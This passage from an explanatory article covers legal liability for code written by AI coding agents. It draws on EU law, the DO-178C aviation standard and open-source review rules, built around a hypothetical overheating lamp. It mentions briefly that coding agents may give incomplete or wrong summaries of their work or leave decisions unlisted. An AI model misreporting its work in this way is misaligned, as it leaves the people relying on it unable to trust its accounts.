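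The European Commission confirmed in July 2026 that reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act would start on 11 September 2026 and the main duties on 11 December 2027 (*Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*). A separate package of amendments, in force since 27 July, changed the requirements and timetable of the EU's AI Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026).

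Technical standards may eventually settle what counts as an effective review. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a product that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates the first supporting standard to 18 November.

### Proposals in Brussels and the position in the United States

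The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a European Parliament debate in October in which Socialist and Green members called for new legislation. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook.

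The product directive already covers a dangerous charger or lamp, whoever wrote its software, so the charger is a poor example of the gap for code that agents write. New legislation would make more difference to harms the directive leaves out, such as purely financial losses.

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU directive. Product liability is mainly governed by state law, and courts have disagreed about when software counts as a product. According to the Stanford article, the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, has concentrated on deceptive marketing and similar practices. On that basis, a company that promised human review and didn't provide it would be an easier target than one that openly relied on agents.

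### Where the rules already ask for reading

Aircraft software offers a precedent for both sides. Aviation regulators accept the DO-178C standard as a way to show that such software is fit to fly. Its objectives are stricter for software whose failure would be more serious. Developers trace each requirement through more detailed requirements to the source code, and write tests from the requirements. They then measure which code the tests don't execute and must account for it.

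That procedure would probably have caught the fault in the lamp. Neither test runs the line that reuses the last reading, so a coverage tool would flag it, and somebody would have to say which requirement it serves. No requirement covers it, so the shop would have to decide what a lamp should do without a working sensor. An ordinary team could apply this check to its most dangerous code without adopting the whole standard.

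DO-178C, aviation's software standard, requires developers to review or analyse the source code itself for all but the less critical software. They check that it follows the requirements and design, meets coding standards and is accurate. This requirement applies even though aviation has relied on traceable requirements and tests for decades, a record that supporters of conformance can cite. If engineers with unusually detailed requirements still examine the code, a team with a page of prose has less reason to feel safe leaving it unread.

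The standard allows software to do part of the analysis. It also lets developers omit some checks of a code generator's output if they first qualify the generator, which means showing evidence that it is reliable enough for that purpose. A coding agent that writes different code on each run and changes with every new model would be hard to qualify. Qualifying a fixed program that checks the agent's output looks more realistic.

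Some open-source projects also require contributors to read AI-generated code before submitting it. In early 2026, the Linux kernel's guidance on coding assistants made the person submitting a change responsible for reviewing all the AI-generated code in it. Agents were not allowed to add the sign-off that certifies a contributor's right to submit the work. LLVM, a project that builds compilers, required contributors to read and review generated code before asking others to look at it. Martin's usual practice would break the rules of both projects. These rules protect the time of maintainers, who would otherwise have to read what the contributor had not, so they don't show that leaving code unread is always careless.

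### Records that could show care

Proof that the shop had been careful would not defeat Maria's claim under the product directive. It could help in a negligence dispute, in a contract dispute with a business customer, or when a regulator sets the size of a fine. The following records would support the shop's case even if nobody had read every line of the code. The list draws on the Cyber Resilience Act's documentation duties and on weaknesses that experiments have found in agents' work, but no law sets out this exact list.

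| Record | What it would contain for the lamp |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Why a person had to read the overheating code but not the code for dimming effects |
| Links between requirements, code and tests | The line that handles a missing reading has no requirement or test |
| Evidence that the checks work | How many deliberately planted faults the tests and the reviewing agent found |
| Agent's actions | The model's version, its instructions, the files it changed and the commands it ran |
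| Decisions the specification left open | "If the sensor doesn't reply, use the last reading" |
| Approval | Who released the update, what they saw and which known problems they accepted |

The list of open decisions would probably have helped most. Omar might not have understood the code, but he could have seen from that one sentence that the lamp would be dangerous if its sensor broke. But an agent can leave a decision off the list, so a different model should compare the list with the code. Records of what an agent did are more reliable than its summary, which may be incomplete or wrong.

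The shop should store these records where neither the agents nor the team can alter them. One of the student teams rewrote its project's history, and a company facing a lawsuit would have a stronger motive to do the same.

Trent (2026), in *SBOMs Under Pressure*, warns that agents often introduce code and dependencies that never appear in lists of software components. If an agent copies a faulty function from another project, the list may correctly name every package the shop installed but still omit the function.

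Detailed records can also hurt the company that keeps them. Maria's lawyer could ask for a log showing that an agent warned about the sensor and Omar released the update anyway. The directive covers only evidence that the shop has, so a cynical company might prefer not to keep logs. That would be risky, because the Cyber Resilience Act requires much of the technical documentation, and a company without evidence would find it harder to disprove a presumed defect.

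Nobody knows yet how much weight courts will give such records. As of early December 2026, the new product directive does not apply to any product, and the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act are a year away, so no court can have ruled under either law on whether strong tests make up for unread code.

In a negligence case, a court would typically ask what a reasonably careful company would have done. Common practice isn't always a good defence, so it might not be enough for the shop to show that many developers now release code without reading it. In 1932, a US appeals court held the owner of two tugs responsible after barges sank in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, and the court held the owner responsible even though most other tugs had none either. By the same reasoning, a court could blame the shop for not having someone read five lines of safety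 code. It could also blame a company that relied only on human reviewers when an inexpensive check by a model would have found the fault.
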